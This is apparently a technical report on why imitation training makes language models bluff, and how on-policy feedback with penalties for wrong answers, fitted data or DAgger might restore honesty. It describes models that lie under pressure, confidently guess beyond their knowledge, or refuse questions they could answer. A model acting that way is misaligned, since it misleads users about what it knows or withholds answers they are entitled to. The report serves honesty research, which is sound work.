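# On-policy feedback as a repair for honesty failures caused by supervised imitation

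## Imitation, on-policy feedback and honesty: the terms

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model first on a very large body of text, then on a smaller set of example answers, and usually after that on scores or corrections for its own answers.

One argument about the later stages of training is that training on example answers teaches a model to state things it does not know, because whoever writes the examples does not take the model's knowledge into account. The other part of the argument is that feedback on the model's own answers can correct this habit, because it acts on what the model actually says.

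### One prompt through three kinds of training

A model given the prompt "In what year did the Iron Bridge in Shropshire open?" could easily confuse 1781, when the bridge opened, with 1779, when workers raised the arch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers 1779 half the time, 1781 a quarter of the time, and occasionally "I don't know".

**Pretraining** is the long first stage of training. Each update raises the probability the model assigns to the token that came next in an existing document. If most documents that mention the bridge also mention 1779, the probability of "1779" after the bridge's name goes up.

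**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** applies the same rule to a fixed set of prompts with written answers. If the demonstrator, a person or a stronger model, gave the year as "1781", the update raises the probability of "1781" and lowers the probability of alternatives such as "1779" and "I don't know". The update is larger when the model gave the written token a lower probability, but it does not depend on whether the model had any basis for the year. Researchers in imitation learning, the field that trains machines to copy an expert's recorded actions, call this method behavior cloning.

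**Reinforcement learning** starts from the model's own answers. The model samples several, a grader scores them, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. It compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

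$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the answer's advantage. Suppose the model produces 1779 twice, 1781 once and "I don't know" once, and the grader gives 1 for the right year, 1781, and 0 for anything else. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The update penalizes "I don't know" with the same weight as a wrong year. If a wrong year instead scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, the average falls to −0.25. "I don't know" is then slightly above average, and the update raises its probability. Whether reinforcement learning favors admitting ignorance therefore depends on the scoring rule.

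GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes distance from a reference copy. Its main weakness is that the model learns nothing from a prompt when every answer in the group earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) addresses this failure. SFT does not have this problem, since training on a written answer can raise the probability of a sentence the model would almost never have sampled.

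### What "on-policy" covers

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given everything so far. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens or, for an agent that uses tools, whole turns. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, draws the usual distinction between on-policy training, which uses text sampled from the model itself, and off-policy training, which uses target outputs from some other source.

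That division hides several choices. A training example has a context (the prompt plus any text before the next action) and a target (the action the update works on), and these can come from different sources. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) therefore separates the source of the contexts from the source of the training signal. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that an answer that was on-policy when the model wrote it stops being on-policy as training changes the model, and that having a teacher rescore the old answer does not make it on-policy again. "Offline" refers to learning from a fixed collection, which is different from "off-policy".

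Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, add a third choice, how much each sample counts, and write the common training methods as versions of one objective:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\, w(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big] - \lambda\, \Omega_i(\theta)$$

The symbols read as follows:

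- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $i$ for the current round of training, and $\theta_{i+1}$ for the parameters that the round produces.
- $s$ is a context, and $p_s$ is the distribution it comes from.
- $a$ is the target action in that context, and $p_a$ is the distribution that supplies it.
- $w(s,a)$ is the weight on that pair.
- $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to $a$ in context $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled pairs.
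- $\Omega_i$ is an optional penalty, for instance on moving too far from an earlier version of the model, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Training holds the contexts, targets and weights fixed while it adjusts $\theta$. The procedure collects contexts, picks an action for each, and raises the log-probability of that action in proportion to its weight, or lowers it if the weight is negative. The methods differ as follows, where $\pi_e$ is the teacher (or expert) and the "student" is the model in training.

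| Method | Who wrote the context ($p_s$) | Who supplies the target ($p_a$) | Weight $w(s,a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT / behavior cloning | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, including GRPO | Student | Student | The advantage, $A(s,a)$ |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | $\log \pi_e(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ |
| DAgger-style training | Student and teacher, mixed | Teacher | 1 |

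**On-policy distillation** trains a student on its own outputs, using a teacher model's probabilities to score each token. If the student writes "1779", and the student gives that token probability 0.5 while the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and the update makes "1779" less likely. This feedback is much denser than one reward per answer. However, a negative weight on one sampled token does not specify what should replace it, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) points out. According to Zhang, public reports on models including Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 describe some form of the method.

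DAgger is an older imitation-learning algorithm in which the learner acts and the teacher labels the situations the learner reaches. It differs from SFT in who writes the contexts, but the target is still the teacher's answer, with the same weight of 1. The contexts need not be fully on-policy. In the DAgger-style runs by Li and colleagues, the probability that the teacher took a given turn started at 1 and never fell below 0.6.

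The weight in the distillation row comes from the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a teacher assigns probability 0.9 to "1781" and 0.1 to "1779", while a student assigns 0.5 to each. The forward KL, with the teacher as $P$, is about 0.37. The reverse KL, with the student as $P$, is about 0.51. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher, so the direction matters most when the student cannot. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimizing the forward KL spreads the student's probability across both peaks and the valley between them, where the teacher has little. Minimizing the reverse KL concentrates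 it on one peak. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that this spreading can produce hallucinations, since the student generates text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

The direction of the KL divergence can be chosen separately from the source of the contexts. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) sets up both directions on both student-written and teacher-written text. Agarwal and colleagues' on-policy loss uses the forward KL on student-written text, which amounts to teacher targets with a weight of 1. Their method therefore sits next to DAgger in the scheme above, although it shares a name with the row above it.

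### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and hallucination

A model's accuracy depends on whether it is right about the world, while its honesty depends on whether it says what it believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods.

"Belief" needs a test if the definition is to do any work. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first put a model under pressure, in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, and record its statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, treat a consistent answer as the model's belief, and count a lie if the statement contradicts that belief. Applied to the Iron Bridge, which opened in 1781, the comparison gives four cases:

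| Belief under neutral questioning | The model says "1781" | The model says "1779" |
|---|---|---|
| 1781 | Right and honest | Wrong and dishonest |
| 1779 | Right and dishonest | Wrong and honest |

The odd case is the model that is right and dishonest. Imagine a user who insists on 1781, offers no evidence, and gets agreement from a model that answers 1779 whenever nobody is pushing. The statement is true, but only by luck. (In the scoring of Ren and colleagues, accuracy applies to the belief, so this model counts as inaccurate as well as dishonest.)

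Accuracy and honesty also diverge in measurements. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computation spent on training, with a rank correlation of 0.87, while honesty under pressure fell, with a correlation of −0.60. The models date from early 2025 or before, and because they come from different developers, the correlations cannot separate the effect of size from that of differences in fine-tuning. The results still rule out using accuracy as a stand-in for honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation for government use in Dutch, likewise ranked GPT-5 highest of its models on factuality and lowest on honesty.

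A test for lies misses the failure at issue here. If a model confidently gives a different year each time it is asked, the MASK procedure records "no belief" and counts no lie. This report therefore defines honesty more widely, as asserting only what the model's own knowledge supports and reporting its uncertainty and mistakes. Liu and colleagues use a similarly wide definition, under which a model should admit the limits of its knowledge and point out when a question has no valid answer. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) includes factual accuracy in its definition, which would make every sincere mistake a failure of honesty. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) requires more than saying what one believes, partly to exclude a speaker who adopts a convenient false belief in order to state it sincerely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*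 (2025) states that honesty has no operational definition if researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent are correct. Only a large set of answers can show this. A calibrated model may still know very little. One that gets 40 percent of questions right and says it is "40 percent sure" of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a reader tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

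A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term covers both guesses presented as knowledge and sincere errors, as when a model has learned the wrong opening year, 1779, and gives it consistently. Only the guesses are failures of honesty, so a falling hallucination rate may mean that a model has learned more facts or that it bluffs less. Abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know") is similarly ambiguous, because a model that always abstains never hallucinates but misreports its knowledge whenever it knows the answer.

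### Two suspected causes

**Covariate shift** is the difference between the situations a policy saw in training and the situations its own actions lead it into. Suppose a model is writing a long history of the Iron Bridge and wrongly puts the opening in 1779 in its first paragraph. It must then continue from a text that contains this error. The demonstrators never made that mistake, so their examples don't show how to notice or retract it. The model may treat the date as correct and make further errors based on it. The concern grows with the number of steps in the task.

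**Knowledge mismatch** concerns the training target. The demonstrator looked up 1781, and the model, which has no reliable memory of the date, learns to state a specific year confidently. A demonstrator can also write "I'm not sure" about something the model knows well. Thinking Machines mentions a related observation, that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence but not its factual accuracy. Knowledge mismatch can arise on the first token of a reply, before the model has made any mistake, even when the prompt is identical to one in the training set and there is no covariate shift. Covariate shift can also occur without knowledge mismatch, since a model can drift into unfamiliar contexts even if its demonstrator knew exactly what it knows.

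The two causes call for different changes to training. Training the student on contexts it generated itself addresses covariate shift. This does not remove knowledge mismatch, which remains as long as the target answers depend on information the teacher has and the student lacks.

### The kinds of evidence

Formal results from imitation learning bound how fast errors can accumulate over a task of a given length and identify conditions under which asking an expert for corrections helps. The bounds are certain given their assumptions, but they don't establish whether a particular language model satisfies those assumptions. "Error" here also means a departure from the expert, which need not be a false or dishonest statement. Experiments with interactive imitation test the same idea on working models, but most measure success at a task such as repairing software, so they are much more direct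 evidence about covariate shift than about honesty.

Controlled fine-tuning studies test knowledge mismatch more directly. A researcher can estimate which facts a model already has, vary the share of unfamiliar facts in the training answers, and count the false statements that result. Comparisons of on-policy with off-policy honesty training, and of one reward with another, can test the proposed repair itself, provided that only one of the three choices changes at a time, but often more than one does. Developers' reports cover the largest models and the training of assistants that people actually use, but a developer typically changes the data, the rewards and the order of stages together, and chooses what to publish. Such reports can establish that a training method coincided with fewer false claims, but seldom which part of the method was responsible.

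## How demonstrations can teach a model to answer beyond its knowledge

Leo Gao set out the knowledge-mismatch argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a blog post from the time of GPT-3. Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ the answer, and $h$ whatever the demonstrator knows and the model does not. The closest imitation available to the model is then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, h)$$

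The right-hand side is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, according to how likely each value is given the prompt, and then answering as a demonstrator who knew that value would. A demonstrator who was sure that the Iron Bridge opened in 1779 would write "It opened in 1779" without hedging, so the model writes the same whenever it guesses 1779. Putting $h$ into the prompt would solve this in theory, but Gao thinks this is impractical because people leave so much unsaid and the model gives no warning when something is missing.

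The model may also lack a skill that the demonstrator has. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely needs a calculator. A model that imitates this person but is worse at arithmetic will also rarely use one, so it will get sums wrong that it could have checked.

The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a similar argument in his 2023 talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which the news site The Decoder reported in detail. Schulman pictures a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off this graph. If the graph already contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to output what it knows. If the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer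 without knowing. The people who write the training data usually can't tell whether the model knows the answer. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on ChatGPT's answers, because the small model has a smaller graph.

Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, made the argument in the same month and put it most bluntly: "supervised training teaches the model to lie". This report calls that behavior bluffing rather than lying. Goldberg applies the argument only to questions that the model must answer from memory, not to summarizing a supplied text or writing a story.

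Some readers of Goldberg's note objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would teach it the missing fact. That may well be true for the question in the training set. Goldberg had already argued that memorizing "Solo" is harmless, but that developers want training to carry over to questions outside the training set, and the habit this example teaches for those questions is naming a film.

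### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a model trains on a large set of demonstrations and then faces 100 new questions of the same kind. The demonstrator knows 90 of the answers and says "I don't know" to the other 10. The model knows 60, all of which the demonstrator also knows. For each of the 40 it doesn't know, it can narrow the answer to ten equally plausible candidates.

On the 60 familiar questions, the model gives the same answer whether it copies the demonstrator or answers from memory. The demonstrator answers 30 of the other 40 questions and declines 10, but the model has no way to tell the two groups apart. Supervised training minimizes the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid x)$, which penalizes the model for giving the demonstrator's words a low probability. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's frequencies. At that minimum, the model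 answers an unfamiliar question with "I don't know" with probability 10/40, or 0.25, and with each of the ten candidates with probability 0.075.

A model that samples from these probabilities abstains on 10 of the 40 and answers 30. One guess in ten is right, so it gets about 3 right and 27 wrong. It answers 90 questions in total, the same number as the demonstrator, but 30 percent of its answers are false.

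The model's token probabilities are perfectly calibrated here. When it answers, it assigns each candidate a probability of 0.1, and each is right a tenth of the time. But its text is miscalibrated. The model states one candidate as plainly as the demonstrator stated a known fact, so a user who reads only the text can't see the model's uncertainty.

Always choosing the most likely token instead of sampling doesn't reliably help. "I don't know" is the most probable complete answer, at 0.25, but models generate answers one token at a time. If every substantive answer starts with "It was", that opening has a probability of 0.75, so the model begins a substantive answer before it has selected a candidate. As a result, it answers all 40 questions and gets about 36 wrong.

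### Feedback that makes guessing costly

Now let the model produce its own answers, and score each one: +1 if it is right, $-c$ if it is wrong, and 0 for "I don't know". If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, the average score for answering is $p - c(1-p)$. This beats abstaining exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the threshold is 50 percent. The model's chance of answering correctly is above that on the 60 known questions but only 10 percent on the other 40. The best policy therefore abstains on all 40, which eliminates imitation's 27 errors along with its 3 correct guesses. With $c = 0$, the threshold is zero, so any guess is better than none. The best policy guesses on all 40 and makes 36 errors, nine more than imitation.

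| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Closest supervised copy | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Best policy under feedback with $c = 1$ | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Best policy under feedback with $c = 0$ | 64 | 36 | 0 |

In this example any penalty above 1/9 would be enough, because the guesses are so poor. Choosing a penalty is harder when the model has partial knowledge. Under $c = 1$, a model that is 60 percent sure should answer, and four in ten such answers will be wrong. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure needs $c = 9$. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Any three scores in that order reduce to a single $c$, which is the gap between the scores for abstaining and a wrong answer, divided by the gap between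 the scores for a right answer and abstaining.

The grader needs the correct answers but doesn't need to know which facts the model has learned. Guesses about unfamiliar facts are mostly wrong, so the scores still depend on what the model has learned, whereas a demonstrator's answers do not.

Reinforcement learning can teach the model to prefer "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it, so Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstaining. In the example above, the ten questions that the demonstrator declined serve as those examples. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

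The reward model's scores also have to resemble the ones above. Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not by how much. Long answers make this worse, since they tend to mix true and false claims, and the people who rank them may lack the information to check. A rater who can't spot an invented fact rewards it like a true one, which encourages guessing even more than $c = 0$ does. One reader of Goldberg's note said that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised models made things up less often than those that also had reinforcement learning. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. If the first reader is right, the result would count against the claim that reinforcement learning reduces invention under any reward, but not against the threshold rule.

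Gao worried about another obstacle, the penalty that developers often impose on a model for moving away from its starting point. They subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the supervised copy, which penalizes a change in calibration like any other change. The best policy then chooses each option with probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the option's average score. For the unfamiliar questions with $c = 1$, guessing starts at 0.75 and scores −0.8 on average, while abstaining starts at 0.25 and scores 0. With $\beta = 1$, the model still guesses on about 23 of the 40 and gets about 21 wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, it almost never guesses.

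### More labels from the same demonstrator

None of the 27 errors comes from drift, since each question stands alone and resembles those in training. Collecting more of the demonstrator's labels with DAgger therefore does not fix them. The model encounters the same questions, the demonstrator still answers 90 and declines 10, and the closest copy of those labels makes the same 27 errors. More labels may teach the model particular facts, but it will still tend to answer the remaining unfamiliar questions. Removing that habit requires a training signal that depends on what the model knows.

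In longer answers the model also reads its own earlier guesses, and the demonstrator's extra knowledge causes a second error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that a prize always follows. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because in its training data the choice of a box always revealed where the prize was.

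In probabilities, with $a$ as the choice of a box:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the model chose without the expert's information, so the action is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. They also simulated a gambling task with five options, in which the expert favored the best one. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong option in two of three runs. In all three runs where it treated them as interventions, it ended up mainly choosing the best option.

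*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers a question about a research paper by guessing that the author is "Maxwell". The model then makes its next prediction from a text that names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who wrote such sentences usually had reasons to, so the model continues as if the name were correct. A bigger model or more of the same data would not help, because the model has learned the pattern in the data correctly.

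Labels from the expert help with this second error. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act, asking an expert who knows the hidden fact what they would have done, and training on the reply. They note that this resembles DAgger, but they give a different reason for doing it. DAgger's advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks if the student can predict the expert's actions exactly, but when the expert has hidden information, ordinary imitation remains biased however flexible the model and however large the dataset.

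The corrected model no longer predicts a prize with certainty, but it still opens a box at random. Similarly, suppose the demonstrator in the 100-question example also supplied the sentence that should follow each of the model's guesses. Nine guesses in ten are wrong, so nine in ten of those sentences would be retractions. The model would still guess, but it would learn to retract most of its guesses immediately afterward.

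In an experiment by Douglas and colleagues, retraining a model on its own attempts also made it much better at predicting whether it had succeeded, but hardly better at the task. They first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions in the code never changed, while the last five varied and were known only to the experts. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, as it always had for the experts. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failed ones marked as failures. The gap between its predictions and the real chance of success, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

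Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible when the text already reveals the hidden information. A model that summarizes a document in its prompt is at much less risk than one that answers from memory.

### Learning to withhold what it knows

A demonstrator can also lack answers that the model knows. Suppose the model knows 5 of the 10 answers that the demonstrator declines to give, so that it knows 65 in total. The closest copy still says "I don't know" ten times, including on those 5 questions it could have answered. The same demonstrations also teach it to guess on 30 unfamiliar questions. Feedback with $c = 1$ would correct both faults, since it rewards the model for answering the 65 questions it knows and declining the other 35.

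Goldberg predicted this for open models trained to copy the answers of OpenAI's models. The student would make up answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and might decline questions that only the student could answer. How often this happens depends on how much the two models' knowledge overlaps. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models on facts from a little-known part of Arabic culture, with 1.58 million labeled test items per model. The models were largely ignorant of the same facts but differed in which facts they knew. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, moving from 12 to 31 billion parameters nearly doubled the number of known facts, and the smaller model almost never knew a fact that the larger one didn't.

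It is therefore reasonable to assume that a larger teacher from the same family knows everything the model knows. Even then, the 12-billion-parameter model would lack nearly half of what its teacher knows about this material. If the teacher is a human or a model from another family, a developer should expect the trained model to also decline some questions it could answer.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

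The threshold rule assumes that the model can behave differently on the 60 familiar questions and the 40 unfamiliar ones. If it couldn't tell them apart, its chance of being right would be 64 percent on every question. It would answer all 100 questions when $c = 1$, making 36 errors, and decline them all when $c = 2$, because the threshold would then be 67 percent. Feedback can adjust how willing a model is to answer, but it can't make the model selective unless the model has some internal signal of what it doesn't know. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "self-knowledge" for the ability to recognize what one knows and doesn't know.

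Researchers often look for an internal signal of whether a model will answer correctly by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They report the probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read activations 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, and predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether its eventual answer would be correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found a similar signal in programming tasks before the model had written any tokens.

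*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) points out that predicting whether a model's answer is correct does not show that the model recognizes its own knowledge. A probe might, for example, respond to how hard the question looks.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that how well probes can detect a model's wrong answers depends on the type of error. They had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to see how much each answer depended on it. Of the 8,787 wrong answers, 84 percent depended on it only weakly. These were guesses about subjects the model hardly knew, such as a birthplace for an obscure person. The other 16 percent came from strong but misleading associations, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.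 Probes separated the guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69 for errors from misleading associations.

This is fairly favorable to the knowledge-mismatch argument, which concerns guesses, because a learned false association is closer to a sincere error. Users will still encounter such errors often, since misleading associations made up nearly 30 percent of the wrong answers for the most popular subjects. Feedback could correct these errors only by changing what the model has learned about each subject, because no general sign of ignorance accompanies them.

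A model may also contain an answer that it never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge by how often a model ranks a correct answer above a plausible wrong one. They compared rankings from a probe with those from the model's output probabilities, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe revealed 40 percent more knowledge on average than the output probabilities did, though only 14 percent more for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

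On-policy feedback has trouble with those cases because it can only reward answers that the model produces. With $c = 1$, it would teach the model to decline a question even when the model holds the answer in some form. A written demonstration could teach the model to give that answer.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) suggests that much of this "hidden knowledge" can be read from the model's output probabilities. The study tested whether a model with 0.6 billion parameters could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model said yes every time, although half were invalid. But the probabilities behind those answers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, close to the 0.96 that a probe achieved. The model's cutoff for saying yes was in the wrong place, and moving it raised accuracy from 50 to 81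 percent. If abstention works similarly, feedback may need to change very little. However, this was a logic task with yes-or-no answers. In a separate test with long routes through a grid, neither the probabilities nor the probe revealed much about the answer, so a new cutoff could recover little.

Larger and more recent models vary widely in whether they act on such signals. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the models' training data ended, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. The models abstained or hedged in anywhere from 28 percent of answers (GPT-4o mini) to 86 percent (Claude 4.5 Haiku). The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic scoring missed some hedged answers. When the researchers restored the missing values to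 the documents, the models answered 99.2 percent of those questions correctly, so an inability to retrieve information from a document doesn't explain the spread. Since the models come from different developers, the study can't show which part of their training made the difference.

### Supervised data fitted to the model

A developer can estimate what a model knows, which weakens Goldberg's argument that supervised training can't avoid teaching invention because nobody has this information. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) samples several answers to each question from the model, then labels the question "known" if all of them are right and "unknown" if all are wrong. The developer can then use ordinary supervised training on fixed targets, with the correct answer for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones. In the 100-question example, perfect labels would produce 60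 right answers, 40 abstentions and no errors, the same result as feedback with $c = 1$.

This reply seems right to me in one respect that the slogan about lying obscures: the argument gives no special role to reinforcement learning.

 What it requires is a training signal that depends on the model's knowledge, and these labels get that from the model's own sampled answers.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the sampling. A model that guesses among ten candidates gets all ten samples wrong only 35 percent of the time, so the strict rule would mark about 14 of the 40 unfamiliar questions as unknown and leave the other 26 unlabeled. A developer could instead write "I don't know" wherever the share of right answers is below $c/(1+c)$, which builds the threshold rule into the data.

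Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had guessed wrongly, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those where it would have guessed wrongly, but only 28 percent of those where a misleading association influenced its answer. It also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on questions with misleading associations instead raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33 percent.

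Fine-tuning also makes fitted data outdated, because it changes which questions the model gets right and how readily it answers, while the labels still reflect the model as it was before. The developer can sample and label again after each round, and doing so more often brings the procedure closer to on-policy training.

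## Covariate shift bounds and the DAgger algorithm

Covariate shift did not affect the worked example because its 100 questions were independent of each other. It can occur in a long reply or a task with many turns, where imitation-learning theory bounds the damage a small error rate can do. DAgger is the standard algorithm for limiting that damage.

### How a small error rate compounds

Most of this theory comes from work on robots and game-playing programs. An episode has $H$ steps. At each step the policy observes a state and picks an action, and the step costs between 0 and 1. The expert always picks the same action in a given state. Behavior cloning produces a learner that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra cost can grow with the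 square of the horizon:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon H^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, $\hat{\pi}$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The bound takes four steps to derive:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert would. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the rate of disagreement at step $t$ of the expert's episodes. These rates average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $\epsilon H$.
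2. The chance that the learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
3. A mistake may take the learner to a state that no demonstration covered. Its training error gives no information about how it will act there, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step. That makes $H - t + 1$ steps.
4. The expected extra cost is then at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t (H - t + 1)$. Since no mistake can spoil more than $H$ steps, this is at most $H \sum_t \epsilon_t = \epsilon H^2$.

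One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil.

Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.001 at every step and never recovers. Step $t$ is spoiled if the learner has erred by then, so the expected number of spoiled steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[1 - (1-\epsilon)^t\right]$$

This comes to about 4.9 steps when $H = 100$ and about 18.8 when $H = 200$, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A learner that recovers immediately loses only the steps on which it errs, or 0.1 steps when $H = 100$ and 0.2 when $H = 200$.

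The bound is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200. This learner's loss is about half that, because its first mistake tends to come partway through the episode. A learner whose mistakes all come at the start does worse, as Janson (2024) shows in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* with a three-state decision process. In the start state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state. The expert always moves to the good state and stays there, earning a reward of 1 at each later step. The learner picks the wrong first action with probability $\epsilon H$. It copies the expert perfectly in the good state, but in the bad state it picks an action that keeps it there.

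The start state makes up $1/H$ of the expert's steps, so the learner's average error on the expert's states is still $\epsilon$. Its mistake in the bad state doesn't count toward that average, because the expert never goes there. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner has a 10 percent chance of losing 99 steps, an expected loss of 9.9. So no general bound could be much lower than $\epsilon H^2$.

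| Learner with $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Steps lost, $H = 100$ | Steps lost, $H = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Never recovers, equally likely to err at every step | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Never recovers, errs only at the first step | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Upper bound, $\epsilon H^2$ | 10 | 40 |

Another example, in Sokolov (2018), *Behavioral Cloning*, is closer to text generation. A model labels a sequence in which every correct label is the same. It copies the previous label but slips with probability $\epsilon$. During training, the previous label is always correct, so the model's error rate is $\epsilon$. After training, the model copies its own labels, and one slip makes all the following labels wrong until another slip reverses it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong labels in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200.

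Sokolov points out that behavior cloning corresponds to teacher forcing, the usual way to train a text model, in which the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words. Researchers call the resulting weakness exposure bias, and some suspect it causes hallucinations in machine translation.

### The DAgger algorithm

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the expert's episodes rarely include the states that follow a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to collect labels for those states. It repeats four steps:

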